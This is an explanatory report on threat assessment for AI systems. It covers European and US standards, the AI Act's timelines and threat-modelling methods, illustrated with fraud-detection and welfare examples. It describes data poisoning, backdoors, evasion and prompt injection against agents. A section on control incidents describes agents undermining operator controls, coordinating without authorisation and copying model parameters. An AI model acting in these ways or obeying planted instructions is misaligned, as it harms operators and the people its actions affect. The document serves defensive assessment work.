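# Threat assessment across the life of an AI system: technical, physical, AI-specific and social threats

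## What a threat assessment covers, from design to retirement

A threat assessment of an AI system is a structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely each problem is, and whom it would hurt. Security engineers have long made such assessments for ordinary computer systems. They list a system's parts, ask what could happen to each, and decide which dangers deserve money and attention. AI systems face the same dangers as other software because they run on the same servers and networks. They also face others because much of their behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer, so anyone who can alter the data can change how the system behaves. An AI system can also treat one group of people worse than another even when it works as its makers intended.

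Much of the European vocabulary for this work is recent. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published a catalogue of threats to AI, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, in December 2020. In *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, Polemi and Praça (2023) argued on the agency's behalf for a wider kind of assessment. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard from the standards organisation ETSI, sets security requirements for each stage of a system's life.

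### Threats, vulnerabilities and risks

A threat is an event or action, deliberate or accidental, that could harm a system or the people it affects. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat do harm. Risk combines how likely a threat is to occur with how much harm it would do.

A scenario from ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) helps to distinguish threats, vulnerabilities and risks. A mid-size software company takes an openly available model, trains it further on extra data, and uses it to detect fraudulent payments. Suppose a fraudster tries to slip false records into the extra data. The tampering is the threat. If nobody at the company checks where its data comes from, that is the vulnerability. The risk depends on how likely anyone is to try, how much money would be lost, and whose money it is. The company can do a good deal to reduce the vulnerability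 by checking its data, even though it can do little about the existence of fraudsters.

ENISA took its description of risk from ISO 27005, a widely used risk-management standard: "Threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". This is too narrow for AI because it covers only harm to the organisation. A fraud model that wrongly blocks honest customers' cards hurts those customers long before the bank notices a loss. ETSI defines harm more broadly, to include damage to health, property or the environment and interference with a person's fundamental rights.

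Threat modelling means systematically listing a system's parts, what could go wrong with each, and what to do about it. A threat assessment adds a judgement of how likely and how serious each threat is. ETSI defines threat modelling as work for the design and development phases. However, it also requires developers and operators to repeat the work when they add or change a setting at any stage, which is a better guide to practice than the definition.

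Threats also differ by cause. Polemi and Praça separate adversarial threats, which come from people who mean harm, from accidental ones, which typically come from mistakes in configuring or running a system. Environmental threats include floods, earthquakes, fires, and failures of supporting services such as electricity. (They put vulnerability in the same list, as if it were a further type of threat. That is a slip, since a weakness is not an event.)

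Some of the 74 threats in ENISA's catalogue appear under more than one heading because they can be either sabotage or error. A wrong label in a training set does the same damage whether someone put it there deliberately or by mistake, so the damage alone may not reveal the cause. An assessor estimates the likelihood of an attack by asking who has the means, motive and opportunity, and the likelihood of an accident by asking how often people make that mistake.

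### The stages of a system's life

ETSI divides the life of an AI system into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Design includes the decision whether to build the system. In development, a team gathers data, trains a model and tests it. Deployment makes the system available to users. Maintenance covers the period of use, including updates, monitoring and retraining. At the end of life, the owner shuts the system down and disposes of what is left, or transfers the model or its data to someone else.

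These phases correspond to four stages in ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. The standard combines design and development into one stage, uses the same name for deployment, and calls maintenance "operations and monitoring" and end of life "retirement".

ENISA's 2020 model is more detailed. It has twelve stages, nine of them before deployment, including separate stages for ingestion (bringing data in), pre-processing (cleaning it and turning it into numbers) and tuning (adjusting the settings that govern training). That detail helps a team find where bad data got in. But none of the stages covers retirement, even though ENISA mentions disposal when it introduces the lifecycle. A team that followed the model would finish by asking whether the system had been worth its cost, and might never ask what to do with the system once it is retired.

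Real systems also return to earlier stages. A model in use can get worse as conditions change, for example when a new regulation alters what an input means or a sensor slowly loses precision. The usual remedy is retraining, which puts the system back into development and exposes it again to every threat at that stage. ETSI therefore advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests.

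### What there is to protect

An asset is anything of value that therefore needs protection. ENISA sorts the assets of an AI system into six kinds, which come into play at different times:

- Data. Raw records arrive at ingestion, and labelled sets take shape during pre-processing. Training, test and validation sets serve while the team selects, trains and tunes a model.
- Models. This heading covers algorithms, the parameters that training adjusts, and the model itself, which stays on the list from selection through to deployment and maintenance.
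- Actors. Data scientists are present at eleven of the twelve stages. Cloud providers matter at ingestion, training and tuning, and outside model providers when a team adapts a ready-made model.
- Processes. These run from data collection, through labelling and training, to maintenance.
- Environment and tools. Communication networks belong to ingestion. Computing platforms matter from pre-processing until the end of maintenance.
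- Artefacts. Examples are data governance policies, summary statistics and model frameworks. A policy has to exist before the first record arrives, while a framework comes into use when the team builds the model.

The list is a good starting point with some odd gaps. It includes no data at deployment or later, although a system in use constantly takes in new data and can leak its training data. It includes cloud services only at ingestion, training and tuning, although the agency itself describes teams deploying finished models in the cloud. Its actors include the people who build, supply and use a system, but not the people the system makes decisions about. ETSI has since added a group for people who may never interact with the system. The 2020 list of assets also has no separate entry for system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a language model, whereas ETSI tells developers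 to log changes to them.

Many of these assets come from outside the organisation. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes AI supply chains as depending on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data, each with its own suppliers. The fraud-detection company in ETSI's scenario started from a model it did not make, so its assessment has to cover other people's work.

### Four classes of threat

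A technical threat is one that any computer system faces. Someone who steals an administrator's password can get into the fraud detector just as they could get into a payroll system.

A physical threat acts through hardware, buildings, power, sensors or the surroundings a system perceives. A flood in the server room is a simple example.

AI-specific threats exist because the system learned its behaviour from data. For example, a fraudster might study which payments a fraud detector lets through and make his own look similar.

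A social threat endangers the fair treatment, understanding or welfare of people, groups or society. For example, the detector might stop honest customers from one community more often than those from other communities, with no one able to tell them why.

A separate AI-specific class is more useful for poisoned data than the technical class, where Polemi and Praça list it, because ordinary software repairs do not fix it. An operator can patch a faulty software library, but patching the software around a model does not remove the effect of bad training data from the model's parameters.

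AI-specific threats include data poisoning, backdoors and model manipulation. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears, so a test without the trigger will miss it. Model manipulation means changing a model's stored parameters, files or settings so that it behaves differently. Researchers define these terms differently. In a 2023 report, Polemi and Praça counted tampering with the model itself as poisoning, whereas *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (Polemi, Praça, Kioskli and colleagues, 2024) set backdoors apart because the attacker works on the model and not on its data. The simplest approach is to treat a backdoor as a result that an attacker can achieve through the training data or the model's files.

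Other attacks target a model in use without changing it. In evasion, an attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong, often by making a very small change to an ordinary input. Data disclosure happens when a model or its outputs reveal information about the training data. An attacker may try to reconstruct that data or only to learn whether it included one person's record, which can itself be harmful if the records came from a clinic. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then follows them. ETSI uses the term more widely, for any prompt that exploits a weakness in a model to produce harmful or unintended output. The potential harm is greater with an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, because following a planted instruction can then mean sending a file or making a payment.

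### Why bias and opacity belong in the assessment

Polemi and Praça's main demand is that an AI assessment go beyond technical and physical threats. They add loss of transparency, loss of interpretability, loss of control over bias and loss of accountability, a list they credit to the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. Transparency is lost when people do not know that they are dealing with an AI system, or cannot learn enough to challenge its decision. Interpretability is lost when assessors cannot explain why a model produced an output. Control over bias is lost when nobody measures unfair differences in a system's errors or keeps them within agreed limits. Accountability is lost when no person or organisation answers for the outcome.

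They start from the idea, taken from the US standards agency NIST, that AI systems are socio-technical, meaning that human behaviour shapes every technical component, from the choice of data to how people act on the output. Social threats can therefore enter anywhere, and they can change while the system is in use. This leads to their second demand, that the assessment be dynamic. A check against a fixed list of requirements soon goes out of date, so assessors have to repeat their work and combine it with automatic monitoring for unusual behaviour.

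In its earlier catalogue, from 2020, ENISA left ethics out of scope and judged each threat by its effect on confidentiality (keeping secrets), integrity (keeping data and models correct) and availability (keeping the service running). It named transparency and explainability as properties worth protecting, but counted them as damaged only when one of those three had suffered first. It listed only "availability" as the impact of unrepresentative training data, a classic source of bias. That is a poor description of the harm from a lending model trained on too few applicants from one group, which stays available but misjudges those applicants. Polemi and Praça want assessors to include fairness and explainability among the impacts they consider, which would cover such cases.

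Bias is a property of a system, not an event, so a security engineer could fairly object to calling it a threat. Speaking of a *loss of control* over bias mostly answers this objection, because the loss is caused by events such as a retraining, a new population of users, or the departure of the one employee who ran the checks. The answer works less well for interpretability. Polemi and Praça themselves observe that black-box and grey-box models, whose workings are wholly or partly opaque, dominate machine learning, so there is often no earlier understanding to lose. "Interpretability gap" is a more accurate term for the part of a model's behaviour that its assessors cannot explain or inspect.

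Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Polemi and Praça say that assessors need to measure how social threats affect individuals, groups and democracies before they can estimate the risks, but acknowledge that no widely accepted scale for this exists yet. In their report, which is non-binding guidance, they argue for what an assessment should include but offer little evidence on how often these losses occur or how much harm they do.

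Polemi and Praça classify bias and lack of interpretability as social threats. In the 2024 paper, Polemi, Praça, Kioskli and colleagues add inequality, misinformation and addiction, and they stress that threats of different kinds contribute to one another. The four classes overlap because "technical", "physical" and "AI-specific" describe a threat's route, while "social" describes its effect. If an attacker poisons the fraud detector's data so that it rejects one community's payments, the threat is both AI-specific and social. A defaced road sign that a driverless car misreads is both a physical threat and a case of evasion, which is AI-specific. An assessor should record such a threat under both classes and count it once.

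Covering four classes of threat at each of the five stages gives twenty combinations to check. Some of these examples follow ENISA's catalogue or the provisions of ETSI's standard, and the rest are illustrations.

| Stage | Technical | Physical | AI-specific | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The team picks an outside component without checking its security | Planners put all the hardware on one flood-prone site | The team picks a model that accepts images when the task needs only text, which gives attackers an extra way in | The team writes the requirements without regard to the people affected |
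| Development and training | An intruder steals the training data | A power cut interrupts the data feeding a training run | An attacker poisons a public dataset | The training data contain too few examples from one group |
| Deployment | A configuration error exposes the model to outsiders | An installer mounts a camera at an angle absent from the training data | The operator installs a backdoored model by mistake | The operator does not tell users about the system's limits |
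| Operation and maintenance | A known software flaw has no patch | A sensor slowly loses precision | A hidden instruction in an email misdirects an assistant | Errors rise for one group and nobody measures them |
| Retirement | Old passwords still work after shutdown | Discarded drives still hold training data | A model passed to a new owner still reveals its training data | A person contests an old decision after the operator has deleted the records |

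Different kinds of evidence apply to different parts of this grid. Official documents record what regulators and standards bodies think an assessor should look for, and analytic methods provide a way to look for it. Mathematical proofs show what no assessment can guarantee. Experiments show that an attack or failure can happen under stated conditions, but not how often it does. Audits measure how working systems treat people. Incident records and surveys cover what organisations notice and are willing to report. The evidence on retirement is mostly case reports.

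## Official taxonomies, standards and laws

Public agencies, standards bodies and legislators wrote many of the lists that assessors use. Usually, a committee of experts read the published research, agreed on terms, circulated a draft and settled on wording that most of them could accept. These documents record informed opinion about what to look for, so their value depends on who took part and what they read.

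### Early catalogues

A group of fifteen experts advised on ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020). They came from companies such as Airbus and Mastercard, from national security and data protection authorities, and from universities. Polemi and Praça, who later argued for a wider kind of assessment, were members, and ETSI was an observer. The group identified threats from specifications, white papers and research literature but, according to a footnote, did not evaluate the assumptions in those sources.

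The method had five steps: decide which security properties the system should have, map the system, identify the assets that need protection, identify threats to each asset, and look for vulnerabilities. ENISA mostly left out the last step, because finding vulnerabilities requires a particular system to examine. It also described seven groups that might attack AI systems, including criminals, company insiders, states and business competitors, and warned that the list was not ranked by likelihood. The catalogue is therefore an exercise in threat modelling rather than a full threat assessment.

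ETSI followed in January 2022 with its *AI Threat Ontology*. An ontology sets out the concepts in a field and how they relate. ETSI aimed to define what counts as a threat to AI and how it differs from a threat to an ordinary system. It considered AI as a target, as an attacker's tool and as a means of defence.

The UK government's 2024 review *Cyber Security Risks to Artificial Intelligence* sorts known vulnerabilities by whether they arise during design, development, deployment or maintenance. It informed a voluntary UK code of practice, which ETSI later developed into a European standard.

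### How NIST sorts attacks

The most detailed official classification of attacks comes from NIST. The first version, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), was a draft that NIST wrote with MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. It was meant to give researchers a common vocabulary. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025), is voluntary guidance by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, who came from NIST, a university, the network company Cisco and the British government's AI Security Institute. They based it on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research, and took comments on a draft.

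They sort each attack in five ways. The fraudster who slips false records into a fraud detector's training data shows how this works:

- Type of system. The detector is predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. Generative AI, which produces text or images, has a separate list of attacks.
- Stage. The attack takes place during training, although the loss comes later.
- Goal. The fraudster wants the detector to accept his payments, so he is attacking its integrity. Someone who wanted to make it useless for everyone would be attacking its availability, and someone after customers' records would be attacking privacy.
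- Capabilities and access. He can add training records but cannot touch the model's files.
- Knowledge. He may know nothing about the model's inner workings, which researchers call a black-box attack. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows them fully.

These distinctions help an assessor choose controls. If an attack depends on adding training records, the company can restrict who adds them. If a black-box attacker has to learn by trial and error, the company can limit how many attempts each user gets.

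NIST also gives each attack a reference number, so two teams can be sure they mean the same attack. One attack can serve several goals. For generative systems, NIST lists prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse (getting a system to do things its makers tried to prevent). It lists prompt injection through hidden instructions separately, as "indirect" prompt injection.

Vassilev and colleagues left out failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. They also made no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on what the system is for.

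The March 2025 edition has less than a page on the security of AI agents. On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft successor, SP 2400-102. In the accompanying bulletin, NIST (2026) said the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their countermeasures, and adds an index of those attacks alongside the general one. It keeps the basic scheme of stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. The separate index is useful because attacks on agents fit awkwardly into the older one. For example, the 2025 index puts "compromising connected resources" under privacy, which is an odd place to look for an attack that tricks an assistant into making a payment. The draft is open for comments until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition is the better choice for now for assessors who need stable reference numbers.

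The draft refers to "SI systems" throughout. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for all AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). An "SI agent" in a US document is therefore any AI agent, whatever its capabilities.

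### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

Security teams also use two less formal resources. MITRE's ATLAS is a public knowledge base that describes attacks on AI as a sequence of tactics (the attacker's goals, such as getting access) and techniques (how the attacker achieves them), with case studies. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of ten serious security risks in web applications, publishes similar lists for applications built on language models and for agents. Its 2025 list for language models ranks prompt injection first, based on contributors' judgement rather than a count of attacks.

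ETSI's standard draws on both organisations. It lists ATLAS as a reference for five of its thirteen principles, and OWASP's AI Exchange, a broader online guide, for ten.

### What the European standard requires

ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, began as a technical specification in April 2025. National standards bodies considered it between September and December, and ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard does not cover systems that academics build purely for research.

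EN 304 223 uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Principle 3 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems. It recommends, but does not require, that they review their threat models regularly and explicitly cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and attempts to learn about the training data.

By contrast, repeating the threat modelling after a change of settings is required. Suppose the fraud-detection company starts letting customers upload screenshots of disputed payments. The model may be the same as before, but attackers can now send it images, so the company has to model the threats again. Developers also have to manage the risk from abilities that the system does not need.

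If developers find a threat they cannot fix, they have to tell the operator, who takes it into account in its own threat model and has to inform the users. ETSI recommends describing the risk, its possible effects and what people can do about it. Passing on this information matters for AI because one company often builds a model and another operates it. But a warning is useful only to someone who can act on it. A bank that learns its fraud detector is open to poisoning can add a manual check, while its customers can do little with that information.

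ETSI leaves operators to choose controls based on cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". It warns that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls in place. It does not say how much risk is too much, and the loss may fall on someone outside the organisation whose tolerance guides the choice.

Principle 13 covers the end of a system's life. An organisation that decommissions a model or system has to involve the people responsible for the data and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. It also has to involve them when it transfers a model or training data to someone else, so that it does not pass on security problems. The wording on transfers is confusing because it requires the organisation to "securely dispose of" the assets it is handing over, which presumably means any copies it keeps. ETSI prescribes no deletion method and no check that deletion worked,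 although case reports suggest that both matter.

### Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act

Unlike these documents, the EU's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists examples, including software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

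Article 9 is the closest the Act comes to requiring a threat assessment. The provider, the organisation that develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate how serious they are in normal use and under misuse it could reasonably expect. It must add what it learns once the system is in use, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

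Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must keep working acceptably despite errors and faults, and resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. The attacks named in the Article are tampering with training data or ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and the exploitation of flaws in the model. Even without an attacker, a system that keeps learning while in use can end up training on its own biased outputs, and the provider has to limit that effect.

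Article 9 would cover a hiring system that rejects qualified older applicants even if nobody had ever attacked the system, but the cybersecurity part of Article 15 would not.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 9 and 15 are not yet enforceable against high-risk systems. In 2026 the EU postponed the relevant rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives the revised timetable:

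| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, and most provisions on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, and enforcement of the rules then in force |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; a duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems already on the market before August 2026 |
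| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates |

The two sets of high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, so the first is delayed by sixteen months and the second by a year.

Even in 2027, the rules may not cover every system one might expect. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but explicitly excludes systems used to detect financial fraud from that category. Articles 9 and 15 would therefore probably not apply to the fraud-detection company for that use, although its system can block honest customers' payments.

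Makers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to evaluate them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce large-scale risks. EU data protection law also requires organisations that handle personal data to match their security to the risk for the people concerned. ENISA concluded from that law in 2020 that the assets to protect are people's exercise of their rights and the information itself.

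### The missing harmonised standards

Technical standards are a large part of the reason for the delay. The Act describes results, such as an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

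The Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research, they missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models and instead pointed companies to a code of practice. Following the code does not bring the same legal presumption.

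Two of the drafts directly concern threat assessment, and both went out for comment in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) deals with cybersecurity and covers the attacks named in Article 15 across the life of a system, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) corresponds to Article 9. According to DIN, the German standards body, it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but contains no acceptable levels. It also excludes risks to organisations themselves, the opposite of the ISO definition that ENISA used in 2020.

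The draft leaves the hardest judgement to the provider. Two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same rate of wrongful rejections. The draft understandably sets no single limit, since the same limit would make little sense for both surgical robots and exam scoring, but a regulator will have to judge each company's criteria on their merits.

To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided in October 2025 that a key draft could skip the formal final vote if the earlier round of comments and voting went well. They would then deal with the comments in the next edition, so the standard could take effect with known objections unanswered. They called the measure exceptional and temporary.

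On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Some lawyers also doubt that the delay will help. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" because they bought time without lightening the requirements. Her argument about the burden of the rules does not show that the threats are any smaller, and a company that does nothing with the extra time will face the same assessment later.

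### Whether bias belongs with security

Official bodies disagree about how much a threat assessment should cover. ENISA's 2023 framework, by Polemi and Praça, includes loss of control over bias in the threat assessment. ETSI cites that framework as a reference for Principle 3 but sets no requirement on bias. ETSI defines AI security as part of cybersecurity and mentions explainable outputs only as a way to help people check a system's work.

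There are good reasons for ETSI's narrow scope. A security requirement such as "keep an inventory of assets" is fairly easy to check, and ETSI has published a companion specification for checking such requirements. Fairness is harder to check because experts disagree about how to measure it. Security staff may also lack the training to judge it. Security work also needs its own methods, such as simulated attacks, because attackers respond to defences.

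The argument for the wider scope is that it can catch problems a security assessment alone might miss. For example, an operator might lower the score at which a fraud detector blocks a payment. ETSI's standard requires the operator to consider whether the new setting creates a security risk. The operator can still comply if the change doubles the number of honest customers blocked in one community, because blocking them is not a security failure. Poisoned data can cause the same increase, in which case a fairness check might reveal the attack.

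ETSI's standard offers those customers little. Its category of "affected entities" covers people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems so, read literally, it excludes a customer whose payment the detector has blocked. The only provision that names the category recommends helping its members during and after a cybersecurity incident.

The AI Act combines the two approaches. Article 9 requires a broad assessment that includes people's rights, while Article 15 sets narrower technical requirements. CEN and CENELEC are following the same pattern. Their projects, as listed by Luxembourg's official portal on standards, Portail Qualité, include a draft on bias alongside drafts on risk management and cybersecurity.

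Separate standards are probably better for the detailed work, provided that one assessment combines the results. The events that require a new security check can also change who is affected by a system's errors. An organisation that follows ETSI's rule on changes could also measure error rates by group at each of these checks, with little extra work.

### When the system itself is the source of the threat

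In most of these documents, a threat comes from an attacker, a mistake or the environment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) adds another source. This voluntary guidance from NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

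The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that undermine the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The action need not involve hacking. For example, an agent might move machinery, contact outsiders or make a payment without authorisation. If the rules nearly failed but held, the agencies call the event a near-miss.

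The definition excludes actions that an attacker caused. An agent that sends out a file because of a hidden instruction in an email is following instructions, though not its operator's. Actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor are also excluded. During an incident, attacker-caused actions may be hard to distinguish from those the definition covers, because the outgoing file looks the same either way. Investigators can tell them apart only if they have a record of what the agent read and did.

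Some of the ten recommended practices are ordinary security measures applied to the agent: operators should give it only the access it needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list, and have a quick way to stop it. Others would make little sense for ordinary software. Operators should limit communication between agents to prevent unauthorised coordination, close off ways for agents to copy a model's parameters, and expect that agents will often find and exploit weak points. The agencies recommend that after an incident, operators check and strengthen the containment before any agent resumes work, and notify the government.

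Control incidents do not fit well into the older schemes. ENISA's seven groups of attackers all consist of people. Polemi and Praça's accidental threats typically come from configuration errors, but an agent can break a rule on a correctly configured system. Control incidents belong in the AI-specific class because they arise from learned behaviour. An assessor estimating their likelihood can more usefully ask what the agent can reach, what it can do and how it has behaved in tests, since the estimate cannot start from who would want to attack.

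AI incidents are still a new category. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on them in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's bulletin on the workshop's report, counts malfunctions and unintended actions as incidents, as well as attacks. It lists an update to NIST's general incident response guidelines as future work.

### How much agreement among experts can show

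Together, these documents give an assessor a good list of things to check and a shared set of terms. If a company's threat model omits poisoning or disposal, a reviewer can point to a published standard that includes them.

The documents are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ENISA took some of its terms from NIST and ETSI, and ETSI later cited both ENISA and NIST. If an early author exaggerated a threat, later committees could easily have repeated the mistake. Committees also lag behind the technology. ETSI's December 2025 standard cited the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for nine months.

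None of these documents measures how often each threat occurs or how well the controls work. An assessor who weighted every entry in a catalogue equally would give a rare laboratory attack as much attention as a stolen password. An auditor can confirm that a company has a threat model, redoes it after changes and deletes old data, but finding out whether these practices reduce harm would require comparing companies that follow them with companies that do not.

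## Methods of threat modelling, worked through on one system

Threat modelling methods help an assessor work out which threats on published lists apply to a particular system. Some methods start from a diagram, others from an inventory or a pack of question cards, and the starting point largely determines what the assessor misses.

Take an invented example. A city's welfare office can investigate only a small share of its claims for fraud, so it trains a model on the results of past investigations. The model gives each new claim a score, and investigators check the claims with the highest scores. An honest claimant with a high score may face weeks of questions and a suspended payment. (Amsterdam tested a real model for a similar job, but all the details and figures here are fictional.)

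### STRIDE

According to *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls*, Microsoft developed STRIDE, a method for ordinary software, in 1999. Analysts first draw a data flow diagram that shows external people and systems, internal processes, the places that store data, and the flows between them. At each point, they then consider six types of threat, whose initials spell STRIDE. Each type violates a property that the system should have.

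| Threat | Property at stake | Example at the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An outsider logs in as an investigator |
| Tampering | Integrity | A clerk changes the recorded result of an old investigation |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The clerk deletes the log entry and denies making the change |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An intruder copies claimants' bank details |
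| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of fake claims stops the scoring |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A temporary worker obtains an administrator's rights |

This method needs an accurate diagram and people who know how attacks work, and the people are harder to find. *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that general methods of this kind have little practical value without experienced security experts, and that even those experts mostly did not yet know the attacks on machine learning.

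Using STRIDE, the welfare office would identify the threat of a clerk changing an old result, because the results sit in a data store and an analyst checks every data store for tampering. But the method doesn't prompt the analyst to consider what happens when the model learns from the changed record and misjudges hundreds of new claims. The six threat types also don't cover a model that treats people unfairly while everyone with access behaves properly.

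### STRIDE-AI

*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) adapts the method to machine learning as STRIDE-AI. The adapted method starts with assets, such as labelled data or a trained model, and applies failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from manufacturing. The owner of each asset lists what the asset is supposed to do. The team then works out how it could fail, using set questions such as "What has gone wrong with this asset in the past?" Finally, a security analyst uses published tables to match each failure to a security property and a STRIDE threat.

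Mauri and Damiani also redefined the six properties. Integrity now covers all information that a model uses or generates during its life. Availability means that the model computes useful outputs, "clearly distinguishable from random noise". They define confidentiality for training data more mathematically. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Replace one record *e* with a random record *r*, and train a second model *F′* on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}. The training set is confidential if an observer learns the same about *e* from watching *F* as from watching *F′*. At the welfare office, nobody would then be able to tell from the scores whether a particular person's investigation was in the training data.

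They tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at each station sign the measurements they send, so the analyst could rule out an attacker who adds false measurements. The signatures did not protect the labels, which the company adds later, so an attacker could still flip them. The welfare office has the same weak point. It may guard the claims carefully, but investigators enter "fraud" or "no fraud" months afterwards, and the model learns from those entries. An ordinary STRIDE analysis could easily have treated the claims and the investigators' entries as one database.

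The method requires a full inventory of assets and takes up their owners' time. Its main omission is fairness. Mauri and Damiani list selection bias as a way raw data can fail, but their tables, like ENISA's 2020 catalogue, have only security headings under which an analyst could record it.

### ThreatFinderAI

Matching assets to threats by hand is slow. von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, automated part of the work in a tool called ThreatFinderAI, which has seven steps:

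1. The user names the most important asset and the security property it most needs.
2. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The software reads the assets off the drawing.
4. It looks up matching threats in catalogues from ENISA, OWASP and MITRE.
5. The user decides which threats are relevant.
6. The software lists possible countermeasures.
7. If the user wants a financial estimate, the software simulates losses from the user's own figures.

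The user needs to know the system well but can know less about attacks, since the catalogues supply that knowledge. Any threat missing from the catalogues will also be missing from the results.

The goal chosen in step 1 can cause users to overlook threats. The tool's developers tried it at a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its goal because a lawyer would check every letter. That cut the display from ten assets to four. The architect examined one of them, customer information, and ended up with three threats. The filter saved time, and the firm's reasoning was sound. If the welfare office made the same choice, it would see the threat of leaked data at once but could overlook altered training records, which damage integrity.

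Von der Assen and colleagues also ran one of the few trials in which people used such a method themselves. Four experts first identified 44 threats in a real design for a platform that shares medical data. Seven other people then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with ThreatFinderAI. Two had master's degrees in data science, three had bachelor's degrees in software or information systems, one was a pharmacist and one was a lawyer. None reported any knowledge of cybersecurity.

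The experts judged that four of the seven participants found all the relevant threats: both data scientists, one of the software graduates and the pharmacist. The participants' usability scores ranged from 45 to 85 out of 100 and averaged 62.

The result is encouraging but is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. The tool's catalogue held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so participants had to recognise threats rather than come up with them. They also had to discard irrelevant ones, and the paper does not report how many they wrongly kept. The experts who wrote the list also judged the answers. No group tried the task with a plain printed catalogue, so it is unclear how much the software added.

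### Methods that include social harm

PLOT4ai is a library of threats in the form of cards. Barberá published the first version in 2022, with 86 threats, after three years of research, as she describes in *PLOT4AI 2.0* (2025). The current deck has 138, according to *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026). AppSec Adventures' *PLOT4AI* (2025) lists the deck's eight domains. One covers cybersecurity, and others cover bias and discrimination, fundamental rights, transparency, accountability and environmental impact.

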